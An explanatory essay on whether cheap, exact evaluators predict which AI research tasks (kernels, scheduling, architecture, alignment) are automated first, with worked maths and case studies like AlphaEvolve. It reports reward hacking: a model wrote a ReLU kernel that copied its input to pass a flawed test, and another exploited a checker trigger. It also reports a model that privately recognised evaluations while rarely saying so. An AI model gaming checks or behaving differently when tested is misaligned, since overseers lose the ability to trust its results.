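# Evaluator availability as a predictor of which AI research tasks automate first

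## The forecast and the terms it uses

AI companies increasingly use their own systems for AI research, including writing code, running experiments and sometimes choosing what to try next. AI will probably take over some research tasks before others. One common forecast predicts the order from a single feature of each task, its evaluator. An evaluator is any procedure that scores an attempt, such as a test suite, a timer, a benchmark or a panel of experts. According to the forecast, AI will first take over the tasks whose evaluators are cheap, exact and automatic, and later those that depend on expensive experiments or human judgment. Work on making AI chips run programs faster would therefore be automated before the design of new models, and research on keeping AI systems safe would be automated last.

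### Two tasks and how to score them

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Engineers work hard to make kernels faster because a model repeats the same few operations an enormous number of times. KernelBench is a widely used set of 250 problems. In each one, a language model is given a working implementation in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and has to write a faster one.

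*Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a typical way to score the answer without anyone having to read the code. The software runs the new kernel on several random inputs and compares its outputs with those of the original code. If the kernel crashes or gives different outputs, the software doesn't time it. Otherwise, the software times repeated runs and reports the speed-up, which is the original's running time divided by the new kernel's. A kernel that takes half as long scores 2.

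Even this score can mislead. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the standard test drew all its inputs from the numbers between 0 and 1. One of the problems was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned the input unchanged. It passed because none of the inputs were negative, with a reported speed-up of 374 times. The standard test also timed PyTorch with a common hardware acceleration switched off. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on and added rescaled and negated inputs, the best model's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. Measurement errors can also hide a real speed-up. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports that a home-made timing loop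 let the chip's clock slow down between trials, which led to the retraction of a real speed-up. Still, the remedy in both cases was to add more automatic checks, which took little effort.

Suppose a researcher has trained a model to stop deceiving its users and wants to know whether the same method will work on a much more capable successor. The direct test would be to put the successor in situations where it could do serious harm and see what it does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can do this safely. Researchers have to use stand-ins: honesty tests, experiments on models with a deliberately implanted flaw, and probes of a model's internal activity. Someone must then judge how far the results carry over to the successor. Combining the results is also difficult, because experiments that share assumptions and methods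 can all be wrong in the same way. The final score is a probability on which experts may disagree. Misbehaviour after deployment would settle the disagreement, but by then the damage may be irreversible.

Mathematical proof does not offer a general way to verify alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result about deciding whether a system has a given alignment property on every possible input. The problem is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, meaning that no one knows an efficient method for all cases. It is undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation, so no method can always give the answer. Narrow properties can still be checked, such as whether an agent takes only approved actions.

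### The main kinds of work

Kernel engineering, compiler work and scheduling are all ways to run a known computation using less time or hardware. A compiler is a program that translates human-written code into instructions for a particular chip, and compiler work improves the translation, for instance by reordering calculations or moving data less often. Scheduling assigns computing jobs to the machines in a data centre. A poor schedule can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory, so it cannot accept another job.

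*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) covers all three kinds of work. It describes a Google DeepMind system for automated search, in which language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The team timed a kernel on real chips. They also timed compiler-generated code and compared its outputs with those of the unmodified version on random inputs. They scored scheduling rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Human experts still reviewed the final compiler-generated code to confirm that it was correct for all inputs, which random tests cannot guarantee.

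Architecture research is the design of a neural network's components, their sizes and the connections between them. Data work covers collecting, filtering, mixing and generating training data, and building the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. In both areas there is usually no correct output to compare with, so researchers have to find out whether a new architecture or dataset produces a better model.

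Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to establish whether they do. Anthropic's alignment team aims to mitigate the risk of catastrophes from future advanced AI, according to the company's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, so some of the systems that the research concerns do not exist yet. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith divides research into "number-go-up" work, which is judged by whether a metric improved; normal science, where people assess experiments and hypotheses in established ways; and conceptual research, where people can do little except think the matter through. He places much alignment research under normal science and some under conceptual research.

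Some alignment tasks do have an automatic score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) targeted ten known failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The paper describes these measurements as only proxies for misalignment in deployment, and its experiments did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. An AI system could therefore greatly reduce a measured failure without settling the question about stronger models.

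### Four properties of an evaluator

In the simplest case, an evaluator is a function that takes an attempt and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for users of AlphaEvolve, recommends building evaluators in layers that check first that the code runs and is safe to run, then that it is correct, and then how well it performs. The guide advises giving partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8 and the search can build on it.

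Evaluators differ in cost, meaning the computing, money and expert time that one scoring takes, and in speed, meaning the delay before the score arrives. They also differ in exactness. An exact evaluator measures what researchers want, or something so close that raising the score reliably means doing better. A proxy metric usually tracks what they want but can rise without it. Finally, evaluators differ in resistance to gaming, meaning how hard it is to raise the score without doing the task. This is separate from the other properties because an evaluator can work well on ordinary attempts and fail once a system optimises against it. For example, the original KernelBench test was a reasonable check on a kernel that computed ReLU, but it didn't catch one that merely copied its input.

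How much compute each evaluation can practically use depends on how many attempts the search needs. Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch, an earlier system that used millions of samples from a language model and needed each evaluation to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so it can use around 100 compute-hours to score a single candidate. As models propose better candidates, searches need fewer attempts, and evaluators that require more compute become practical.

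The table roughly places the six kinds of work. The last row refers to the hard part of alignment research, which is judging whether a method will still work in stronger models.

| Task | Cost | Speed | Exactness | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Low | Fast | High, given a fair baseline | Moderate; hidden inputs help |
| Compilers | Low | Fast | High, apart from rare inputs | Moderate |
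| Scheduling | Low | Fast | As good as the simulator | Moderate |
| Architecture | High | Slow at full scale | High at full scale, lower in small trials | Fairly high |
| Data work | High | Slow at full scale | Mixed | Mixed; test questions can leak into the data |
| Alignment of stronger models | High | Slow; may need later events | Low | Low |

Architecture research has a fairly good evaluator. Researchers can train a model with the new design and measure its pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. But a full-scale training run takes far more than 100 compute-hours, so researchers mostly test designs on small models as a proxy, and a design that wins at small scale may lose its advantage in a large model. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), excludes much of the optimisation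 of full-scale training from the easily verified tasks for the same reason. He is unsure how to classify data work and practice environments, since it is hard to tell whether an environment is sound and unclear how much harm a flawed one does.

In alignment research, evaluators have low resistance to gaming because the model under test may recognise the test. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's measurements on its Mythos model. Probes of the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised an evaluation in 29% of test transcripts, but the model said so in only about 1%. A kernel cannot behave well only while it is being timed unless someone or something writes that behaviour into it.

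A checkable task has results that a computer can score quickly and with few resources. A judgment task needs experts, slow experiments or later events to assess its results. Full-scale architecture research is a judgment task because its experiments are slow, even though its result is a number. A small architecture experiment with a fixed metric can be a checkable task.

### What "automated" means

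"Automation" can refer to very different levels of AI involvement. AI may assist, speeding up parts of a task while a person directs and reviews the work. It may lead under supervision, completing most of the task from a general request while a person corrects it and approves the result. Or it may complete the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) uses a finer 0-to-5 scale that includes all three levels.

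Public forecasters often differ in which of these they mean. Lermen reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an autonomous "research intern" by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the strictest meaning in May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gave a probability of about 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could train a more powerful successor with no human involved. For the same date, Greenblatt put 30% on "parity", the point at which a company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, and perhaps 26% on full automation, where dismissing them would slow progress by only about 5%.

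### The forecast as an order in time

The forecast makes sense only if the degree of automation stays fixed across the comparison. AI assistance with kernels in one year and fully autonomous alignment research in a later year would prove nothing about order, since assistance generally comes before autonomy in any task. So let T(k, d) be the date at which AI first does task k to degree d as ordinary practice at a leading AI company. For each degree d, the forecast is:

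T(kernels, d) < T(architecture, d) < T(alignment, d)

"Kernels" here includes compilers and scheduling, and "architecture" includes data work. "Alignment" means only the judgment tasks in alignment research, and the benchmark-scored tasks should be automated earlier. The inequality predicts an order but no dates. It would hold whether the three steps took twenty years or eighteen months, although it would matter much less for planning if they took eighteen months.

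Several authors developed the order in stages. In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei set out the general principle in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, tying the ease of training AI on a task to how verifiable the task is. In *Verifiability*, published in November 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI will automate. In April 2026, Greenblatt applied the idea to the parts of AI research. In a June 2026 paper, Lermen gave the most explicit defence of the last step in the order, arguing that automation favours research on capabilities over research on alignment.

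### What would count for and against it

Anyone testing the forecast has to classify tasks by their evaluators before looking at how well AI does them. Otherwise, they can label any task AI succeeds at as checkable after the fact, since most tasks can be scored somehow. Karpathy, in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, says that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", and suggests a council of AI judges even for writing. A score from such a council would still rank low on exactness, and the classification should record that.

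The best support for the forecast would be a dated record of real work showing that AI led kernel and scheduling projects while people still led comparable projects in architecture and alignment. Tests of a single model could add to this if it did much better on checkable tasks than on judgment tasks that take a skilled person equally long. It would be even more telling if researchers built an exact, easy-to-run check for a task that had lacked one, and automation of that task then sped up sharply, because the task's subject would be unlikely to explain the change. In each case the results have to hold up under stricter scoring, as the fall from 1.43 to 0.88 shows.

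The forecast would be in doubt if AI led architecture research or the assessment of alignment methods while kernel work still needed close human direction. It would also be much weaker if AI improved as fast at judgment tasks as at checkable ones, so that tasks automated in no stable order. A high score on an alignment benchmark would not count against the forecast, because such a benchmark turns part of alignment research into a checkable task.

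Tasks could also automate in the predicted order for some other reason. Karpathy now attributes the uneven abilities of models to both "verifiable" and "labs care". Companies build more training environments for economically valuable work, such as code. Kernels have a good evaluator and large commercial value, so their early automation fits both explanations. The two explanations could be tested against each other on tasks with good evaluators that companies have neglected, and on tasks with poor evaluators for which they have trained models heavily. If AI took over the heavily trained tasks first, evaluator availability would be a weaker predictor than the forecast implies.

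## Why a cheap, exact check should bring automation sooner

An evaluator can bring automation sooner in three ways. Developers can train a model on its scores, so the model already does the task well when someone assigns it. An AI system can use the scores while it works, dropping bad attempts and improving good ones. Developers can also use the scores to compare versions of a model or its tools and keep whichever does better. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, wrote that he had underestimated AI on easily checked software tasks partly because he had not fully accounted for how checking helps both developers and the AI as it works.

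### Training on checked answers

In verifiable-reward training, a program checks the model's answers, for instance by comparing them with an answer key or running the model's code against tests. Earlier methods instead used a second model trained to predict human ratings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 model and credits DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with popularizing the approach.

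One round of a common version, group relative policy optimisation, goes as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, say eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. An answer's "advantage" is (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

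If two of the eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failing answer about −0.58. The update makes the model more likely to produce answers like the two that passed, without requiring an explanation of why they were right.

If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The weights don't change, however accurate the checker is. The same happens if all eight pass. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G answers contains both passes and fails, where p is the chance that a single answer passes:

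s = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

A group of eight is useful 99% of the time when p = 0.5, but only 0.8% of the time when p = 0.001. At the lower value, the model has to produce about 1,000 answers for each group it can learn from. That is practical if a check takes a second of computing, but not if each check is a large training run, as it would be in full-scale architecture research.

Even a free, exact check is useless if the model never succeeds. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model maps with ten branches, each ten steps long, and asked for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. A program can check such a path exactly. The model never found a correct path under any of four training methods, including three that should have coped better with rare rewards. When the researchers mixed in an equal number of easier maps, with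 five branches of five steps, the model eventually learned to solve the hard maps too, using the same check and training algorithm. Other easy maps didn't help. After practising on maps with only two branches, the model often explored two branches of a hard map and then stopped.

Developers can also give credit for partial progress. *RLVP* (2026) describes four attempts to fix a bug that all fail the final test. An attempt earns a bonus if it ran the tests or made measurable progress, and a penalty if it used destructive commands or edited the test files. The attempts then receive different rewards, so training can continue. But partial credit can also reward the wrong behavior. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs together with proofs that they met a specification. Rewarding programs that merely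 compiled made training possible in the first experiment, but it also encouraged template code that did little more than compile.

Checkers also make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studied random errors using J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected). While J is above zero, errors mostly slow learning. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a model trained with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% after training on correct rewards. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. In another experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

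These results slightly change what the forecast should require of an evaluator, because a noisy check that nobody can game may be better for training than an accurate one with a single exploitable flaw. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs on one or a few chips, Verma (2026) reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### Searching with a score

Automated search improves a single piece of work without changing the model's weights. *EvoRank* (2026) describes the steps of an AlphaEvolve-style loop. For each new version, the software picks a "parent" program from a database, along with a few others for context, and puts their code, scores and feedback into a prompt. The model edits only the parts of the program it is allowed to change, and the software stores the scored result for later rounds.

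Since the aim is to solve one problem, the solution doesn't need to work on any other. Wei compares this to overfitting, which is usually a fault in machine learning: a model fits its training examples so closely that it fails on new ones. A faster kernel found by search has no new examples to fail on, as long as the evaluator covers the inputs the kernel will receive in use.

An evaluator might only pick the best of many independent attempts, or it might also guide later ones. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) separated these effects in an experiment on control programs for mobile networks. Each method used the same small Claude model, the same 64 proposals per run and the same rule for choosing the final program. The best score kept rising when the model revised earlier programs using their scores, but it rose little after the first few proposals when the model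 wrote new programs from the prompt alone.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, found a similar effect with a stronger model on 40 programming contest problems. Each method could use 600,000 tokens per problem, or about $4. The first method wrote 96 separate programs per problem and kept the best. The second tested only 54 but revised them using the test results, and it scored 133 points higher on the contest's rating scale. The third filled much of each prompt with programs from an archive, so it tested only 27 programs and did no better than the first.

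More detailed feedback also helped somewhat. With error messages and a result for each test case, the model fully repaired a partly failing program on its next try 52% of the time, compared with 36% without them, although the final scores did not clearly differ. A compiler error points to a line of code, whereas a disappointing pretraining loss gives a researcher one number and little idea of what to change. Kernel work may therefore have an advantage beyond its cheap, exact check.

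### A target for developers

Developers choose between models, training data, prompts and software tools partly by running each option on a benchmark. Greenblatt calls this an "outer loop" around training. It takes far fewer evaluations than training or search, because a team may compare only a handful of options. Developers can therefore use slow tests and paid experts, and the outer loop favours checkable tasks less strongly than training or search does.

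A quick check helps because it lets developers test each option on many examples. Verma found that the ranking of several options on 36 examples changed when the test grew to 500. Scoring 500 kernels takes little effort, but scoring 500 research plans would be a major project because each plan needs several hours from an expert.

### The arithmetic of cheap attempts

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

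1 − (1 − p)^n

A budget B buys n = B/c attempts, where c is the cost of one attempt, including the check. Suppose each attempt has a probability of success p = 0.001 and the budget is $1,000. At $1 per attempt, there are 1,000 attempts and the chance of at least one success is about 63%. At $100 per attempt, there are only ten and the chance is about 1%.

This assumes that the evaluator recognises a success when it sees one. Suppose instead that it wrongly passes a share f of bad attempts but never rejects a good one. The share of accepted results that are good is then:

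p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, about 9% of the results that pass are good. On average, 1,000 attempts would produce one good result and ten bad ones that pass. The table shows how both calculations change as the model improves.

| Success chance per attempt | At least one success, $1 attempts | At least one success, $100 attempts | Accepted results that are good, f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
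| 0.0001 | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 65% | 92% |

To reach 63% with $100 attempts, the model's chance of success on each attempt would have to rise from 0.001 to about 0.095. A check that makes attempts 100 times cheaper therefore helps about as much as a 95-fold increase in that chance. This is the main reason to expect the task with cheap attempts to be automated first, since the expensive one has to wait until the model improves that much. If models improve quickly, the wait could be short, and once they usually succeed on the first attempt, the cost of a check hardly affects whether they can do the task.

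In practice, the chance of success varies from problem to problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that many problems had correct answers among the samples, but only rarely. A cheap, exact check helps most on these problems and does not help when none of the answers are correct. Feedback also raises the chance of success during a search, so independent attempts are only a baseline.

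When a check accepts some wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right limits how accurate repeated attempts can become, whatever the budget, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and then ran a much larger set. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the basic tests but failed the larger set, a pattern that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reproduced on three coding benchmarks. In the 2024 paper, when bugs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't accept invalid proofs, although the statement proved may still be the wrong one.

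The cost c should include any human time spent on checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds a model of automation in which an AI has to produce the work cheaply and a person has to be able to verify it affordably. As AI gets cheaper, verification makes up more of the cost. In the same model, companies may have an incentive to deploy AI without checking its work where verification is too expensive. A company could then automate a judgment task early but badly. So even if the forecast is right about when AI can do alignment research well, it could be wrong about when companies hand the work over.

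### Which tasks have a good enough check

Wei calls his principle the "verifier's law", and he lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions by how good they are, so it can show small improvements.

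The five conditions put AI research tasks in the same order as the forecast. Kernel work meets all five fairly well. Full-scale architecture research fails on speed and on running many checks at once, because each check takes so much computing power. The hardest alignment questions fail because nobody has the right measurement. More computing power would help with architecture research but not much with these alignment questions.

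A task's place on this scale can change. Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests.

Karpathy has a shorter list, based on whether an AI can practise a task. The environment must be resettable, so that the AI can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Only the last condition is about the evaluator, so a task with a perfect evaluator could still fail the other two. Karpathy thinks progress on tasks that fail these conditions has to come from imitating people or from skills that happen to carry over from other training.

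Both lists mainly concern training. Greenblatt also asks who can do the checking, and sorts tasks into three levels:

- Tasks that the AI can easily check for itself while it works.
- Tasks that developers can check in training or testing, but that the AI cannot easily check for itself.
- Tasks that are harder to check at all.

Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* makes a similar distinction between the top two levels. A coding task that comes with its own tests can still be checked when the AI is in use after training. A competition mathematics problem is easy to check in training, when the developer has the answer key, but without the key, checking an answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. An AI can sometimes build a weaker check, for example by writing tests from plain instructions.

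Greenblatt thinks the largest gap is between tasks where the AI can check its own work and all other tasks. AI systems often make poor decisions and fail to notice. With a test suite, they can keep finding and fixing their mistakes, so a poor decision slows the project but rarely ruins it. Training alone doesn't give them this protection. This is his impression from working with the models, and he did not measure the gaps.

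If Greenblatt's hierarchy is right, kernel work would be automated well before the rest, because an AI can run and time a kernel itself. The hierarchy supports the other half of the forecast less well, because the gap between full-scale architecture research and alignment research would be smaller. An AI can't easily check its own work in either. Parts of architecture research would also be automated earlier, since Greenblatt counts implementing a precisely specified architecture and running some small experiments among the easily checked tasks.

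He adds that checkable tasks differ in how far an AI can get by making small improvements. Distributed software and programs that depend on a clever algorithm are hard to build this way. A kernel that needs a new idea could therefore take longer to automate than a routine one checked with the same timer.

### Other explanations for the same order

Tasks with good evaluators tend to have other advantages. In *The Anatomy of a Good Environment*, Rodriguez (2026) observes that AI has done best in fields such as mathematics, code and board games, which score well on every property that helps training. That makes it hard to tell which property explains the success.

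Some of these tasks are easy to split up. A reply to Greenblatt's essay argued that a huge team could also complete many of his large software tasks, even if each person knew little about the project. To help rebuild an existing program, someone can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, fix that failure and leave. The project might take one person years, but no step takes more than a few days. The reply concluded that this ease of division explains most of AI's success on the very longest tasks. Greenblatt largely agreed, but noted that he had in mind budgets no larger than the cost of human labour, so the AI was not succeeding through unlimited effort.

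The explanation based on ease of delegation overlaps with the one based on evaluators. A test suite divides the work into small jobs, one for each failing test, and helps keep workers from breaking each other's work. A single number, such as a speed-up or a pretraining loss, does neither. If ease of delegation is the main cause, tasks with a large test suite should be automated sooner than tasks with a single score that is equally exact and takes as little time and compute.

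Another possible cause is how much a model can practise a task. In a June 2026 conversation with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI had been so slow to learn ordinary computer use, even though it is easy to check whether a parcel is on its way or an event is booked. He answered that these tasks lack "grindability". A developer can copy a code repository hundreds of times and let a model try the same change in every copy. The identical starting points also make it easier to see which action caused a success. But a developer who ran a thousand simultaneous attempts at the same Amazon checkout would soon be blocked, and building replicas of websites is laborious. Patel stressed that he works outside the AI companies and called this a naive theory.

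Karpathy's first two conditions already cover most of what Patel describes, and so does the arithmetic if c includes the cost of an attempt. But Patel's point does change what a forecaster should look at, because a cheap evaluator is a poor predictor of early automation when the attempt itself is expensive or impossible to repeat. In AI research, this matters most for work on live systems, such as changing a full-scale training run or a model that people are already using.

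Training data could also produce the same order. It includes a lot of code, with many fast implementations of common operations, but no successful examples of making a vastly more capable AI safe, because nobody has done it. Greenblatt attributes some of AI's skill in cybersecurity to its wide knowledge of the field. But he has seen AI complete very large checkable projects whose solutions were not on the internet, so copying cannot explain those results.

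How much companies spend on a task, the "labs care" half of Karpathy's "verifiable" and "labs care", may also affect how soon it is automated. Patel suggests that AI companies spend billions on mathematics for the publicity. Companies also pay for the test suites, so a good evaluator may partly be a sign that a company has already decided to automate the task. If so, evaluator availability would still help forecasters predict which tasks automate first, but giving alignment research a better evaluator would speed up its automation less than the forecast implies.

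Finally, easily checked tasks may appear to automate first partly because progress on them is easier to measure. Wei supports his law by noting that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but he also says that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check. This record shows that AI gets good at measurable tasks, but it is weak evidence about unmeasured ones, where AI could have improved without anyone recording it.

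### Telling the causes apart

The comparison that separates the effect of evaluators from that of investment also works for the other rival causes. AI should take over the tasks in the middle column of this table first if the evaluator matters most, and those in the right-hand column first if the rival cause does.

| Rival cause | Good check, without the rival advantage | Rival advantage, without a good check |
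|---|---|---|
| Easy to delegate | An algorithm that depends on one new idea | A broad literature review |
| Practice at volume | Purchases on live websites | Essay writing |
| Training data | Kernels for a new chip with little published code | Literary criticism |
| Investment | Scheduling for a small, unprofitable industry | The conversational style of a commercial chatbot |

Patel thinks progress has been slow in computer use, which he regards as checkable but hard to practise. He thinks it has also been slow in essay writing, which a model can practise thousands of times but which has no exact score. If both impressions are right, fast progress requires both a good check and plenty of practice.

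Controlled experiments can isolate the evaluator's effect more cleanly. The mobile-network experiment held the model, its training data and the number of proposals fixed, so the steady improvement must have come from the search procedure and its use of scores. In the experiments with faulty checkers, training with a sound check gave 85.6% accuracy, and training with an exploitable one gave 0.6%. Differences in investment or in how easy the task is to delegate cannot explain that gap, so the evaluator has an effect of its own. But these experiments compare good and bad evaluators on the same task, while the forecast compares different tasks over several years, where the other causes could still outweigh the evaluator.

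A stronger test would be to build a good check for one of two similar tasks that lack one, then compare how soon each is automated. Researchers would also have to track spending and new training data for both tasks, since a company that pays for a better check will often pay for more practice problems at the same time.

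## Automated search on kernels, compilers and scheduling

Companies now routinely use automated search to make existing computations more efficient. These successes are the main evidence for the forecast, because many come from real work and the gains are easy to measure. Most of the systems work like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues announced four improvements that AlphaEvolve had made to Google's own computing.

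| Target | Evaluator | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling rule | Simulator that replays past workloads | Google's existing rule | 0.7% of worldwide computing capacity recovered |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel for Gemini | Running time on real chips | Experts' existing rule | 23% faster on average |
| Attention kernel | Running time, with a comparison of outputs | Compiler-optimised code | Up to 32.5% faster |
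| Arithmetic circuit in a chip | Checks that the circuit still computes the same function | Designers' existing circuit | Fewer bits in the circuit |

The scheduling rule helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. For each machine that could take a job, let c be the share of its free processors that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that Novikov and colleagues published gives the machine this score, and the highest score wins:

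score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 16 free gigabytes has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 free processors and 64 free gigabytes has m = 0.125 and scores about −4.9, so the rule picks the machine with less memory. On the larger machine, the job would leave 56 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it, a problem VentureBeat calls "stranded resources".

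The rule is short enough for engineers to read and debug, which was part of its appeal to Google. By the time of the announcement, it had been running in production for over a year, so the 0.7% is an average from live data centres and doesn't depend on the simulator being accurate.

A kernel used by Gemini, Google's family of language models, multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles. The best split depends on the matrix's shape, so AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses well across many shapes. The team collected shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and tested the result on the other half to check that it worked on new shapes. The search took days of automated experiments, whereas experts had needed weeks.

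The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%, because training involves many other operations. Suppose a kernel takes up a share s of training time and becomes k times as fast. The share of training time saved is:

s × (1 − 1/k)

With k = 1.23, the part in brackets is about 0.19, so a 1% saving implies that the kernel took up roughly 5% of training time. Even an instantaneous kernel would have saved at most that 5%.

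The attention kernel lets a language model relate the words of a text to one another. AlphaEvolve edited the kernel's low-level instructions, which a compiler had already optimised and engineers rarely touch. It also removed unnecessary bits from the circuit that multiplies matrices in Google's TPU chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the new version was correct. However, Novikov and colleagues note that standard chip-design software independently found the same saving at a later stage. The circuit edit is therefore better evidence that AI can safely edit a chip design than that it improved this one.

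### Wider use by 2026

A year later, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, it had found better cache replacement policies, which determine what a computer removes from its fast memory when that memory fills up. Earlier work of this kind had taken people months. AlphaEvolve also cut unnecessary data writes in Spanner, a Google database, by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

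The compiler result was more modest. AlphaEvolve provided "insights" for new optimisation strategies that made software take up nearly 9% less storage space. People may have done much of the work to turn those insights into a compiler change. A program's size is also easier to measure than its speed, which varies with the machine and the input.

Meta has published the most detailed account of kernel automation in production. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that writes kernels for Meta's ad-ranking models, which run on NVIDIA, AMD and Meta's own MTIA chips. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for one type of chip, and Meta would have to rewrite thousands of kernels for each new generation of chips, which arrives every 12 to 18 months. KernelEvolve starts from a specification, tests candidate kernels for correctness, times them, and feeds measurements from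 the chip back into the search. This reduces the work from weeks to hours.

KernelEvolve passed all 250 KernelBench problems and produced correct versions of 160 standard PyTorch operations on each of three hardware platforms. These results measure correctness, not speed. On Meta's production workloads, its kernels ran up to 17 times as fast as PyTorch. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the KernelBench test, the best model they examined was slower than PyTorch on average, so a perfect KernelBench pass rate is weaker evidence than the kernels Meta deployed.

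Meta needs some kernels to exist more than it needs them to be fast. Its ranking models use over 200 operations to prepare data, and if a chip lacks a kernel for even one, the model may have to split its work between that chip and separate processors. In one production model, this split raised 99th-percentile latency from 61 to 97 milliseconds. A correct kernel can avoid the split even if it is fairly slow. In these cases Meta therefore mostly needs correctness, which is pass-or-fail and the easiest property for software to test.

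*KernelEvolve* is also relevant to a rival explanation for the early automation of kernels, that training data contains so many of them. The system could write kernels for Meta's proprietary MTIA chips even though code for them is absent from language models' training data, which suggests that a large stock of examples isn't essential. But Meta's engineers had given it a knowledge base about the chips' constraints, so the evaluator doesn't fully explain its success.

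Researchers have also applied search to serving, which means running a trained language model for its users. A serving policy determines which machines handle which requests and when to rearrange the machines. Better plans take longer to compute, and the machines keep following the old plan in the meantime. Rearranging the machines also temporarily disrupts service. In an experiment in *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a policy that always planned and rearranged as thoroughly as possible took 33% longer to finish the work than the best balance would have, and one that did as little of both as possible took 40% longer.

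The right balance shifts with demand. A policy tuned for steady traffic lost 40% of its throughput during bursts, and one tuned for bursts lost 35% during steady periods. The team's system, Autopoiesis, therefore keeps searching for better policies while the service runs. A language model rewrites the policy to suit recent demand and the available machines, and a lightweight evaluator, calibrated to imitate the live system, scores each version. Its policies beat existing serving systems by 34% on average and by up to 53%. These figures come from research experiments, so they are less reliable than the 0.7% that Google measured in production.

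In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, had written a C compiler from scratch at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler was around 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux operating system. Carlini wrote almost none of the compiler himself and spent most of his effort on the tests and the environment around the agents.

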